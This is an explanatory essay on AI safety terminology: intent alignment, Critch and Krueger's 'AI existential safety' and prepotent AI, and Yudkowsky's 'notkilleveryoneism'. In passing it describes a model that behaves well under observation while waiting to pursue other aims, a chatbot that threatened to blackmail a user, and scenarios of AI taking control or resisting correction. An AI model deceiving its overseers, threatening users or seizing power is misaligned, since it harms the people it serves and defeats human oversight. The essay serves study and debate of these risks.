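A definition based on intent is most useful in the last case. Two models could behave identically under observation, one because it wants to help and the other because it is waiting for a chance to do something else. Hubinger classes such deception as an intent alignment failure because the model is trying to do the wrong thing. Behavior alignment would not distinguish the two models until the second one acted. But the distinction is hard to use in practice. Kenton and colleagues note that researchers can't just ask a model what it is trying to do when they don't know whether to trust the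 answer.

### Catastrophes caused by obedient AI

The main objection to making intent alignment the goal of research is that an AI can fully satisfy Christiano's definition and still help a murderous operator kill or enslave everyone else. Krueger argued in 2023 that alignment is not the same as existential safety, and this case is a clear example of the difference.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) develops the objection into a dilemma about an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity. If the AGI is misaligned, it may take control for itself, since power is useful for almost any goal. If it reliably does what its operators want, they can use it to take control, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with so much power. If many people have AGIs, any one of them could try to take control. A would-be dictator also needs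 the AI to be aligned, at least up to a point, because a misaligned one would not reliably follow orders.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some alignment methods could in principle reduce the risk of takeover without increasing the risk of misuse, but that many current techniques plausibly make misuse more likely. They therefore want to combine alignment with good governance, AI control methods and work on robustness. O'Keefe raises a similar concern about ordinary crime. An agent that is only intent aligned would in many cases break the law if this served its principal, so he proposes giving it a separate motive to obey the law.

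*Intent alignment should not be the goal* argues that solving intent alignment first could increase existential risk. The first people with obedient AGIs would have a reason to obstruct any AGI that answered to democratically chosen values, because it would take away their advantage. The post recommends that researchers work on this "societal" alignment first.

The worry about incentives is reasonable, but the proposed order is hard to carry out. Developers who want an AI to pursue democratic values must get it to try to pursue them. If their method works for any goal, they have solved most of intent alignment, and a dictator could use the same method. The proposal works only if some methods work much better for shared values than for one person's orders. Grietzer's argument about goals and training methods leaves that possible, but nobody has shown such a method for AGI.

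*Aligned with Whom?* describes the same gap from an economic point of view. It uses *direct alignment* for whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, and *social alignment* for its effects on wider groups, including harms the operator imposes on others. Better engineering can help with direct alignment, but social alignment problems usually come from conflicts between people, which would remain even if every AI did exactly what its operator wanted.

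This objection counts against the claim that intent alignment is sufficient for safety, which Christiano did not make. In the interview with Filan, he said there were "a lot of non-alignment risks" associated with AI. So the definition can stand, but a company that announces it has solved intent alignment would not have shown that its AI is safe for everyone else.

### Whether current models try to do anything

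Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise", and the word "trying" was part of the problem. He thought it was a mistake to say that a model is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet people mostly don't aim at it. He doubted that it made sense at all to ask what very weak systems are trying to do.

In 2021, Kenton and colleagues found no mathematical way to express intent, and thought it unclear whether the systems of that time had any. They saw more progress on incentives. Researchers can use a diagram of causes and effects to work out when an agent would gain from, for example, tampering with its own feedback. This method requires only that researchers can predict the system's behavior well by treating it as if it had an objective.

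According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have. Much current research therefore uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as its working definition of alignment.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think we can already speak of goals in current systems. They also consider whether a future AGI might have no consistent goal, only habits that training had reinforced in particular situations. They reply that a system able to do all human intellectual work would almost certainly be able to plan, and could then work out that power is useful even if its goals were untidy. If they are right, the word "trying" will describe future systems better than present ones. Researchers who want to test intent alignment today can still rely only on a model's behavior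 and what they can find out about its internal workings.

### How papers used the term in 2025 and 2026

The phrase "intent alignment" kept its meaning in at least some technical work. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shape a model, defines alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI is trying to do what a human wants. It adds that people sometimes call this intent alignment, and sets aside the question of whose purposes the machine should serve. The definition matches Christiano's almost word for word. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the same sense but drop the word "intent", calling it alignment "in a narrow technical sense".

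Christiano used "intent" to mean what the AI was trying to do, but other definitions refer to what humans intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society. Its example is an early version of a chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user. The report counts this as misalignment because nobody intended the threats. For Christiano, it would also matter whether the chatbot was trying to do something its operator didn't want or had just produced the threats by mistake.

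This reading predates 2026. O'Keefe's summary described intent alignment as a relation between some property of the human and the *actions* of the AI, and listed Christiano's definition beside others that were only about behavior. The misreading is easy to make because "intent alignment" sounds like alignment with someone's intent.

If alignment is defined by what a human intended, people can also disagree about what that was. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the fact, and recommends setting the target before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a developer who dislikes an outcome can always say that the model was misaligned, even if nobody had thought about that outcome beforehand.

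*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals that now share the word "alignment". *Task reliability* compares a system's measurable behavior with its developers' intentions. *Takeover avoidance* is about what a future AGI would be optimizing for, and *social judiciousness* is about the effects of deployed systems on society. Christiano's intent alignment combines parts of the first two. It is about what the AI is aiming at, as in takeover avoidance, but the standard is what a person wants, as in task reliability.

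The difference affects which research counts as alignment work. Reducing a chatbot's tendency to make things up improves task reliability, but Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover might object to this work because it makes the system more competent without making its goals safer. Under Christiano's definition, it would count as alignment work only if the model had known it was making things up.

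## AI existential safety

AI existential safety is the goal of reducing existential risk from AI, and the term also refers to the research and community devoted to it. Intent alignment is a property of one AI system in relation to the person it works for, while existential safety depends on what happens to humanity when many people and companies use AI at once.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger made the main early case for the name. Critch was a mathematician at Russell's research center in Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how each of 29 areas of AI research could make human extinction less likely. They wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length.

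### Why they wanted more than "AI safety"

Critch explained the problem with the name "AI safety" in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Around 2015 and 2016, he said, people who cared about extinction had used the term as a euphemism for preventing it. He wasn't sure this had been a mistake, because computer scientists at the time hardly discussed the harm their work could do. By 2020, though, he had heard many people say that navigation for self-driving cars was not really AI safety, and he wondered what the term could mean if it didn't include keeping an AI-driven car from crashing.

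Critch also suggested reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous, and said the paper would still make perfect sense. He did not mean this as a criticism, but he and Krueger wanted their own readers to keep extinction in mind throughout, whether those readers put the chance of it at 1% or 30%.

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger similarly writes that people popularized "existential safety" to fight the dilution of "AI safety".

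Critch and Krueger wanted to keep existential safety connected to ordinary safety work. They thought the AI systems in use in 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence, but that solutions to some of their problems might also work for more capable systems. Other solutions might fail as AI improved, leaving people with a false sense of security. They also expected research in AI ethics to help. An unfair or unaccountable system may not physically endanger anyone today, but if AI came to run much of the world, the rules for governing it could determine whether people survived. Existential safety is therefore a special case of safety as a goal, but some of the research that serves it comes from outside the field of AI safety.

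### Two definitions in six months

ARCHES is about human extinction. Critch and Krueger chose this focus because people can agree fairly easily on what extinction is and that it would be bad. In the interview, Critch said he used "existential risk" only for risks of human extinction, although he knew Bostrom had meant more by it. He suggested "societal-scale risk" for other very large dangers, such as a permanent totalitarian regime. People could then work together to prevent one without first settling whether it would be worse than extinction.

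*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), posted on 19 November, widened the definition of AI existential safety to preventing AI from posing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction" in moral significance. This is closer to Bostrom's usage, but it brings back the argument Critch had tried to avoid, because people have to decide whether a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction before they know whether it counts. Critch thought the term would last because it answered the question of what it had to do with existence, but his narrower definition from the summer answers that question better.

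Even extinction has unclear cases. Critch and Krueger left open whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but digital copies of human minds carried on. They doubted the answer would change much of the research people could do at the time.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger also avoided making superintelligence the starting point. They introduced the term *prepotent AI* for an AI system or technology whose deployment would change the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

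- The change is at least as great as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of humans could stop or reverse it, even if everyone in the group agreed to try.

An AI could meet both conditions without being better than people at everything. It might outdo the world's scientists and engineers at research, copy itself and use up resources faster than anyone could respond, or manipulate nations into handing over what they control. Similarly, a virus can kill a much more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system.

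Prepotent AI would not necessarily kill anyone, so Critch and Krueger call it *misaligned* only if humanity could not survive its deployment. This standard is so low that an AI that permanently enslaved humanity but kept people alive would not count as misaligned, although it would under almost any other definition. Critch and Krueger chose this threshold because their document was about survival, and they noted that other work might need a different one.

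Critch and Krueger thought human survival would be difficult by default. People need a narrow range of temperatures, clean water, breathable air and complicated food, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. An unstoppable change to any of those conditions could be fatal, even if nobody had designed the AI to harm people. This argument depends on an AI that changes the planet without enough regard for its inhabitants. Critch and Krueger did not estimate how much effort it would take to build an AI that left those conditions alone.

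### Delegation instead of alignment

ARCHES describes the relationship between people and AI as *delegation*. People want something done, and they give responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. Successful delegation depends on three human abilities:

- **Comprehension** is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do.
- **Instruction** is the ability to convey to the system what it should do.
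- **Control** is the ability to keep or regain control of a situation when the normal ways of understanding and instructing the system fail.

Critch and Krueger compare delegating work to an AI to a chief executive, Alice, giving work to an employee, Bob. Alice needs some idea of how Bob works, and she has to explain what she wants. She must also be able to cancel his building access or fire him if he starts behaving erratically. An AI is harder to understand than Bob, whose behavior Alice can often predict by imagining herself in his place. In one experiment they cite, researchers made a toy turtle that an image classifier labeled a rifle from almost every angle, a mistake few people would have predicted.

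In "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger preferred the term "delegation" to "alignment" because it is easier to extend to groups. It is fairly clear what it means for one AI to be aligned with one person, but much less clear when the AI serves several people who disagree. With several AIs, "aligned" could mean that each one serves its own user or that their combined effect is good. In an interview, Critch gave the example of choosing between living 80 years and taking a 1% risk of death to double that lifespan. Some people would accept the risk and others wouldn't, so an AI that takes such risks for everyone can't be aligned with all of them.

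ARCHES calls delegation from one person to one AI *single/single*, and delegation from many people to many AIs *multi/multi*. Critch and Krueger thought single/single delegation would quickly lead to multi/multi. Once someone can reliably direct a powerful AI, the developer has a reason to sell copies, competitors have a reason to imitate it, and outsiders will want a share of control. Critch and Krueger still called alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society.

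Critch worried that solving single/single alignment would release powerful AI systems into the economy, possibly before anyone had worked out how large numbers of them should interact. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post responding to the interview, quotes his argument that a company can't sell a powerful AI until it can get the AI to do what a customer wants.

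The blogger had never examined the assumption that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe, and gave it up after hearing Critch's distinction. One reader's change of mind is weak evidence that the new terms work in general, but it is an example of the effect Critch and Krueger hoped the terms would have.

### Critch's ratings of research areas

In his November post, Critch scored ten research areas from 0 to 10 for how much new contributions would help existential safety. He called the scores "entirely subjective". He also scored how neglected each area was, meaning how far its technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary. The table shows five of the areas.

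| Research area | What it studies | Help to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | How an AI can learn what people want | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | How several AIs learn by trial and error while interacting | 2 | 4 |
| Interpretability | How people can understand what happens inside a model | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | How algorithms can combine the wishes of many people | 7 | 5 |
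| Accountability | How society can hold AI systems and their makers responsible | 8 | 7 |

Preference learning is the clearest example of an area that matters much more for alignment than for existential safety. It is central to alignment in the everyday sense, because an AI that doesn't know what its user wants will struggle to provide it. Critch counted even a Netflix contest as an alignment problem. But he gave preference learning one of the two lowest scores for existential safety. A possible reason, based on the interview, is that he expected companies to solve the problem anyway, since they make money when an AI does what the customer wants.

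Research on groups didn't always score higher. Interpretability got an 8, although Critch classed it as single/single. Multi-agent learning got only a 2 because he expected companies to use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Even research on teaching those machines to cooperate might help them cooperate at people's expense.

Critch gave accountability a high score partly because regulators rarely demand something that companies can dismiss as technically impossible. Companies find it harder to refuse if researchers have already published a way to comply. He therefore thought computer scientists could help most by working out what society would demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years and showing in advance that it was feasible.

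He scored each area's educational value separately. *Agent foundations*, the mathematical study of agents and their decisions, got a 3 for helpfulness but an 8 for what it could teach a person about existential risk. One of his examples shows why a failure rate that would be excellent for most products is much too high if a single failure causes extinction. If people perform an AI operation a million times, they need to be about 99.99994% sure that each one is safe to be even 55% sure that none causes extinction, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55.

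Christiano questioned the reasoning behind another low score, a 1 for making AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Critch thought companies would release a system once it was reliable enough, so better research would mostly lead to an earlier release. Christiano replied that companies also care about speed and other qualities, so some of the progress would make the released system more reliable. Critch answered that reliability matters enough to treat it as the only factor. InstructGPT fits Christiano's view a little better, because that research improved a system that customers were already using.

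Filan objected to how highly Critch valued accountability. He wrote that public demands for it can be unjust or useless, and that established companies sometimes capture their regulators and use the rules to keep out competitors. This weakens the case for treating accountability as good in itself, and a researcher who makes a bad rule feasible does not clearly make extinction less likely.

### Krueger's three meanings of "AI alignment"

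Krueger returned to the difference in a short 2023 forum note. He thought people used "AI alignment" to mean getting AI systems to do what we want, to mean getting them to *try* to do what we want, and as a new brand for the community trying to prevent AI from causing human extinction. He wanted to reserve the term for the second use, intent alignment.

Krueger objected to using "AI alignment" to mean getting AI to do what we want, because that describes most AI research. When a commenter looked for a suitable name for such work, he suggested "AI engineering". He wrote that machine learning researchers find it "annoying and ridiculous" when people worried about extinction act as if nobody else wants systems to work as intended.

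Calling the community "alignment" creates a different problem, because it suggests that intent alignment is the only way to make humanity safer. Krueger gave four reasons for distinguishing intent alignment from AI existential safety.

A moderate improvement in intent alignment might mainly increase demand for AI. People would put slightly more obedient systems in charge of more tasks, including some the systems still couldn't handle safely. Krueger argued that the case for a perfectly aligned AI is much stronger than the case for each small step toward one, not that better alignment is always bad.

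Perfect intent alignment might not be enough either. He imagined everyone waking up a million times smarter, and thought the world might end by noon. People in this thought experiment become much better at getting what they already want, as they would with perfectly obedient AI, and some people want to hurt others.

Governments and companies can also reduce the risk without any technical progress, for example by agreeing on limits. Some useful technical work is not alignment work. Krueger mentioned assurance, which means finding out whether an AI can be trusted. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he writes that this may be much harder than alignment, because developers train models by trial and error and can't easily see what goals the models have learned. A company could be unable to prove that its AI is aligned, or could wrongly believe that a misaligned one is safe.

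Krueger thought having good terms from then on mattered more than the history of the word, and linked to Khlaaf's paper on safety engineering as making a similar point.

### A catastrophe in which every AI obeys

Existential safety covers catastrophes that nobody wants, as well as those caused by an AI obeying a murderer. Critch's example in the Future of Life Institute interview was pollution. Alice drives to work to get there on time, and almost all of the harm from her exhaust falls on other people. Everyone else has the same reason to drive. He thought AI was most likely to cause extinction through side effects like these, which no one in particular was responsible for.

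Suppose an AI runs each of 1,000 companies and does exactly what the company's owner wants. A cheaper manufacturing process would save each owner $1 million a year. Each company that adopts it would also cause $5 million of environmental damage, which the 1,000 owners share equally. An owner who adopts the process therefore gains $1 million and suffers only $5,000 of the resulting damage. The AI explains this honestly, and the owner tells it to go ahead.

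If all 1,000 owners make the same choice, each suffers $5 million of damage and loses $4 million overall. Any owner who stops alone gives up $1 million to avoid $5,000 of damage. Suppose the damage builds up from year to year until people can no longer grow food, but the factories don't need food and can keep running. Every AI was intent aligned to the end, and every owner would have preferred that all the companies had stopped.

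Because these AIs obey, for a long time the owners could still prevent the catastrophe by agreeing to shut down the process. Critch and Krueger call AI *extinctive* if it leads to extinction that people could have prevented at every point. They thought this category might be very important but did not make it a focus of ARCHES. If the damage became irreversible before the owners agreed, the system of companies would have become prepotent, even though every AI had obeyed.

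People sometimes solve such problems. ARCHES cites the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. That is fast for a treaty but would be very slow for an economy run by machines. As a contrasting example, ARCHES cites the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs produced a sudden collapse.

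In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano suggested that aligned AIs could represent people's interests in markets and democracies and help them negotiate. In the example, the 1,000 AIs might draft an agreement to stop using the process and check that everyone kept it. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not automatically make society healthier, and might only speed up a destructive outcome. He wanted developers to build AI that fits into society from the start, with a structure that outsiders can inspect and recognize as fair.

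The example proves only that obedience does not guarantee survival. It doesn't establish how likely this kind of catastrophe is, which was the main disagreement. Critch thought extinction was most likely to come from problems other than individual AIs being misaligned with their users or makers. Christiano agreed that improving institutions was among the most important things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He still thought making AIs try to do what their developers want was a direct way to reduce the risk.

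### Objections to the name

"AI existential safety" is long, and one commenter on Krueger's note complained that people easily shorten it to "AI safety", which can also refer to the safety of self-driving cars. "Safety" can also suggest "community safety", a term for dealing with problems such as harassment. The commenter couldn't find a phrase for the technical work that was reasonable to say aloud.

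ARCHES abbreviated "existential safety for artificial intelligence" to ESAI, which means nothing to an outsider. Krueger's "x-safety", which he had used in his 2021 thesis, works better. People in the field immediately understand the "x" because they know the term "x-risk", though others still need it explained.

Critch predicted that people would stop using "AI safety" to mean existential safety as the field grew. According to Krueger, people now use it that way again. Some people may have stopped saying "AI existential safety" because "AI safety" came to convey part of the same meaning.

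Dai, who had suggested "AI x-safety", pointed out that "existential" covers more than literal existence. People who know only the everyday word will think of extinction, without the other outcomes that Bostrom's readers would include. Critch's change of definition suggests that asking people to use the term carefully won't easily fix this. Another commenter expected any term to be watered down if it became mainstream before the ideas behind it did.

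It is also difficult to say which research belongs under the name. Krueger did not think anyone could cleanly separate technical work on existential safety from other work, so he wanted the term to refer to the problem and the community it motivates. Arbital's definition of alignment had a similar weakness, but preventing extinction is a more specific goal than producing good outcomes, so a skeptic can more easily question whether a project serves it. Someone who improves a shopping assistant can easily argue that it produces good outcomes, but would find it much harder to explain how it helps prevent human extinction.

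### Who uses it

Writers other than Critch and Krueger also use the name. The book chapter *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline: A History of AI Existential Safety* applies it to formal work from the 2000s, well before Critch and Krueger wrote. The chapter also describes even earlier speculation as the beginnings of "the alignment problem", so the two names still appear together.

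The Future of Life Institute interviewed Critch on what it then called the AI Alignment Podcast. It later used "AI existential safety" as the name of a research community and of fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Its AI Safety Index grades AI companies on existential safety separately from current harms. The category covers a company's preparation for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including its strategy and its research on alignment and control. In the July 2025 edition, no company scored above a D in this category.

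The index uses the terms much as Critch had proposed, with "AI safety" for the whole subject and "existential safety" for one part of it. But it grades each company separately, so all 1,000 companies in the example could earn an A for excellent plans to control their own AIs and still together make the planet uninhabitable.

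## AI notkilleveryoneism

"AI notkilleveryoneism" is a deliberately plain name for work on stopping AI from killing everyone. It covers roughly the same problem as AI existential safety, but people can understand the name without having read Bostrom. legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism* reproduces a Wiktionary entry that credits Yudkowsky with coining the word in 2023.

### How Yudkowsky arrived at the word

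Yudkowsky had switched terms before, from "Friendly AI" to "alignment". In the LessWrong discussion *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, one participant reported seeing him tell people that "AI alignment" was the preferred term. Another, who taught undergraduates a little about the subject, liked "AI safety" better because newcomers found it far clearer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's language became blunter in 2022. On 1 April he announced that MIRI was changing its mission to "Death With Dignity" (TIME, 2023). That June, *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, used the phrase "an AI not killing everyone", which "AI notkilleveryoneism" later turned into a noun.

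The term may be slightly older than the dictionary's date. On 21 March 2023, a post on MIRI's blog introduced its subject as an overlooked class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". It put the old name in parentheses and didn't explain the new one, so regular readers had probably seen the term already, most likely in Yudkowsky's posts on Twitter.

A LessWrong commenter quoted him as complaining that the older name, "AI safety", now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". Another commenter took this to mean the work of critics such as Timnit Gebru, and objected that people usually call that work AI ethics.

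### The argument for an ugly name

The rough reasoning behind the term is that respectable words attract people with other aims, who change what the words mean. An ugly, literal word should attract few of them and so keep its meaning. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the same reasoning in 1905, when he gave his doctrine a deliberately ugly name.

The history of the term "AI safety" supports the claim about respectable words, because researchers with no interest in extinction took it up for their own work. The history of "alignment" supports the claim less well, because OpenAI's own alignment researchers helped widen that term. An ugly name would not have kept them out, since they already worked in the field. A literal name might have stopped them from widening it, because it would have been hard to describe improving a chatbot's manners as progress in notkilleveryoneism.

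A commenter in another LessWrong discussion gave a political reason for wanting a separate name. People who think chatbots are too prudish dislike the terms "AI safety" and "alignment". If they hear the same terms from someone worried about extinction, they may assume the worry is a new excuse for a policy they have already rejected. The commenter called the two camps "AI-don't-say-mean-things-ists" and "AI-don't-kill-everyone-ists". The commenter thought the second camp had more to lose from sharing a name, because it needs support from both political parties.

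The claim that an ugly word attracts few people seems true, but the word also put off people who shared Yudkowsky's aims. A professor applying for a grant, or a civil servant who wants to set up a government office, has good reason to avoid it however much they fear extinction. The word puts off people who need to sound respectable, and that need is not closely related to what they want to prevent.

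The word's literal content supports the claim that it will keep its meaning. As the same commenter pointed out, almost everyone in recorded history would agree about whether somebody had killed everyone, while people disagree about what counts as a mean remark and change their minds within a few years. But people can still argue about which research helps prevent everyone from being killed. The person replying to the commenter thought that an engineer who can't keep a model from swearing when a user tries to make it swear probably can't keep it from blowing up the planet either. On that view, work on a chatbot's language could count as notkilleveryoneism, and the name could broaden in much the same way as "alignment".

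The dictionary definition shows a small sign of this. It defines the term as "AI safety", with the aim of preventing "harms such as literal human extinction", and "such as" makes extinction one example among several. This may only be an editor's loose wording, and most people who use the term do seem to mean extinction. However, so few people use it that there has been little pressure for its meaning to change.

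### Objections to how it sounds

The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* page lists a 2023 post by bhauth titled "'notkilleveryoneism' sounds dumb". The obvious reply is that the name is supposed to sound dumb, because a name that nobody would adopt for prestige can't also sound impressive. Anyone who accepts the argument for an ugly word has already accepted this drawback. It matters less on Twitter, where a silly word can make people laugh and remember the point, than in a hearing or a grant application, where it gives a skeptic a reason to stop listening before the argument starts.

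The blogger nostalgebraist objected to the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" by asking who on earth would want to be a "not-notkilleveryoneist", a remark that Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, quotes in *Response to nostalgebraist*. The name makes anyone who disagrees with Yudkowsky about AI sound as if they favor mass death.

Nostalgebraist also thought the plain words were misleading. Everyone alive today will die with or without AI, probably within a hundred years. People who talk about notkilleveryoneism often care a great deal about the millions of years after that, which an ordinary listener would not guess from the name.

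Byrnes replied that they want to avoid a bad long-term future and also don't want AI to murder them or their children. When there are two reasons to solve a problem, he saw nothing wrong with starting with the more intuitive one. This is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, because someone who cares only about the next fifty years still has a good reason to oppose extinction and doesn't need to hear about the far future first.

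### Whether AI would kill literally everyone

A commenter under Byrnes's post raised a more serious problem. He thought that if misaligned AI took over the world, there was a less than 50% chance that it would kill every human, though he also saw a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die.

His first reason was that the AI might be at least slightly kind, just as humans probably wouldn't kill every last alien if they came across some. His second was that it might gain something by sparing people, for reasons involving trade and decision theory. Keeping some humans alive would take so little of a very powerful AI's resources that even a weak reason could be enough.

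Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of an AI takeover, and a 30% chance that a takeover would kill everyone. They then put the chance of extinction at 12%, and the chance of a takeover with survivors at 28%. The name leaves out most of what they want to prevent. The commenter compared this to a person who says they work on stopping Vladimir Putin from killing everybody in the United States. If asked, the person would have to admit that they don't really expect him to do that, and that they actually worry about what he would do with more power.

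*But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong post, argues instead that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, a hostile article in Truthdig, quotes the best-known version of the reasoning, that people "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". An AI doesn't need to hate people to use up the resources they live on.

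The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the argument for extinction assumes that AI would be completely indifferent to humans, and the commenter doubts that assumption. Yudkowsky also allows for some strange exceptions. In a passage the commenter quotes, he says he sometimes mentions the possibility of "being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later". The commenter complained that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares usually say that everyone will die and admit such possibilities only when pressed.

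Byrnes accepted part of this and changed a sentence in his post to refer to the *possibility* of AI killing all humans. He also said that someone can work on notkilleveryoneism without claiming that extinction is more than 90% likely, but that they shouldn't present a high probability of takeover as the probability that AI will "kill everyone". The commenter still thought the name was misleading by default for anyone who didn't consider total extinction a central outcome.

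That seems too strict as a general rule about names. Fire departments spend much of their time on medical calls, and nobody finds the name dishonest. The objection has more force when people use the word to persuade. Whether a hostile AI kills everyone or keeps a few people in a zoo makes little difference to someone like Yudkowsky, who cares about the very long term, but it could matter a lot to somebody whose main concern is whether their family survives.

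The name can also understate the problem. In *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, a short blog post of 10 May 2023, Worley was glad that people could finally discuss the danger, but added that it still felt weird to talk about the stakes being "higher than merely killing all humans". If the name is taken literally, notkilleveryoneism would completely succeed even under a permanent AI dictatorship that kept everyone alive, which would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

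*Populectomy.ai* later introduced the word "populectomy" for a massive and violent reduction in the population caused by AI, short of extinction. Its creator expects this outcome and hoped the name was pithy "without being glib".

### A goal without a method

The term names the outcome researchers want to avoid, but not how they plan to avoid it. Pocket calculators and the chatbots of 2023 already meet the goal of not killing everyone. One forum writer wrote that people can already build AI that won't destroy the world, and that the hard part is building one that is both safe and powerful enough to matter.

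The name "notkilleveryoneism" doesn't make it obvious that Yudkowsky also wanted AGI to do something extraordinarily useful, or that he considered a risk of a billion deaths acceptable if the alternative was near-certain extinction. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out some "pivotal superhuman engineering task" with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that anyone who got that far could probably reduce the risk to under 5% with slightly more effort.

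Notkilleveryoneism also has the advantage that it doesn't specify a method. Unlike "alignment", it can include treaties and limits on computing as well as work on an AI's goals. Worley thought people might have to rely on social coordination for quite a long time before anyone found a technical solution.

A commenter on Krueger's 2023 note suggested a way to use both terms. If a suitable name were available, they would rename the AI Alignment Forum to some easier-to-say version of "The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum". Alignment research would still appear there, but only insofar as it helped with that goal. The MIRI post similarly used "(alignment)" after the new word to specify which part of the problem it covered.

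This may also be why Christiano had some sympathy for the joke name, even though he objected to Arbital defining alignment by good outcomes. The joke name also refers to an outcome, but a much more definite one, and people who study what an AI is trying to do can still use the word "alignment" for their work.

### "Doomer" as the name that critics used

The term never became the usual name for people who worry about extinction. In 2023, TIME still described Yudkowsky as a founder of the field of "AI alignment". Many critics and some friends called him and those who agreed with him "doomers".

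"Doomer" was already an internet word for people with bleak views about peak oil or the climate. One LessWrong post argued against using it in discussions of AI because it turns a belief about evidence into an identity, which makes people slower to change their minds and easier to dismiss without answering their arguments. The post also objected that the word sounds like an insult, is used more by outsiders than by the people it describes, and is vague. When the writer asked a few people at a party what it meant, some said someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 80% or more, others included anyone who was seriously worried, even at 5%, and others meant only a group of researchers around MIRI.

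A critic in the comments replied that people who want others to drop a word have to offer a replacement. He wrote that the movement spent tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program, so people were bound to talk about it and need a name for it. He had been told that "AI safety" now belonged to a different group and that "doomers" was rude, so he chose the rude term over the inaccurate one. He considered "notkilleveryoneism" unsuitable, but promised to switch if the movement agreed on a name and used it.

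The critic was right that the movement had left a gap. Yudkowsky's campaign discouraged people from using the two names that outsiders knew, and the word he offered instead describes a field more easily than a person. "Notkilleveryoneist" would be awkward in a newspaper. But the critic's argument justifies a short word without showing that it has to be insulting. He admitted that "AI pessimist", the name suggested in the post, wasn't terrible.

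Another commenter objected to it, pointing out that Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are very pessimistic about AI but are also fierce critics of the doomers. Someone else proposed "MIRI-style pessimist" for people who hold a set of beliefs, including a high probability of doom and the expectation that AI will have little effect on the world until shortly before it becomes dangerous. The writer of the original post liked that term.

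Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, proposed separate terms based on a person's *p(doom)*, their estimated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster.

| Bensinger's term | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | Below 2% |
| AGI-wary | About 2–20% |
| AGI-alarmed | About 20–80% |
| AGI-grim | Above 80% |

He suggested other words, such as "AGI eventualist", for people's views on whether and when anyone should build AGI. This separates how likely people think catastrophe is from what they think should be done, which "doomer" combines. Two people who both put the risk at 10% can disagree completely about whether to stop. The terms haven't caught on. They are much clearer than "doomer", but they work only for people who have a number in mind and are willing to share it.

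Some people adopted the insult "doomer" instead. Byrnes sometimes calls himself one. He conceded that this was probably bad for clear thinking and public relations, but added that "it sounds cool." One commenter said that people at several organizations in Berkeley also used the word without meaning any harm.

### Where the word survives

"Notkilleveryoneism" is still used online, mainly as an in-group word. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, uses it to distinguish the risk of extinction from other concerns about AI. On X, an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes posts warnings and jokes for a general audience. Its handle is AISafetyMemes, so people searching for the older name can find it too.

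These are places where a writer can explain the word once and rely on regular readers to remember it. They also suit its tone, because the word is half a joke and works best when the writer wants to sound exasperated that anyone needs to specify that AI should not kill everyone.

### The title of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their 2025 book for the general public *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which keeps the bluntness of the coinage but uses only ordinary words. The book reached far more people than the coinage did, and Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes it as a New York Times best seller. Its sales show that the message was not too grim for a wide audience. They don't prove that the wording was better, because the publisher's publicity and two more years of alarming progress in AI also contributed a lot.

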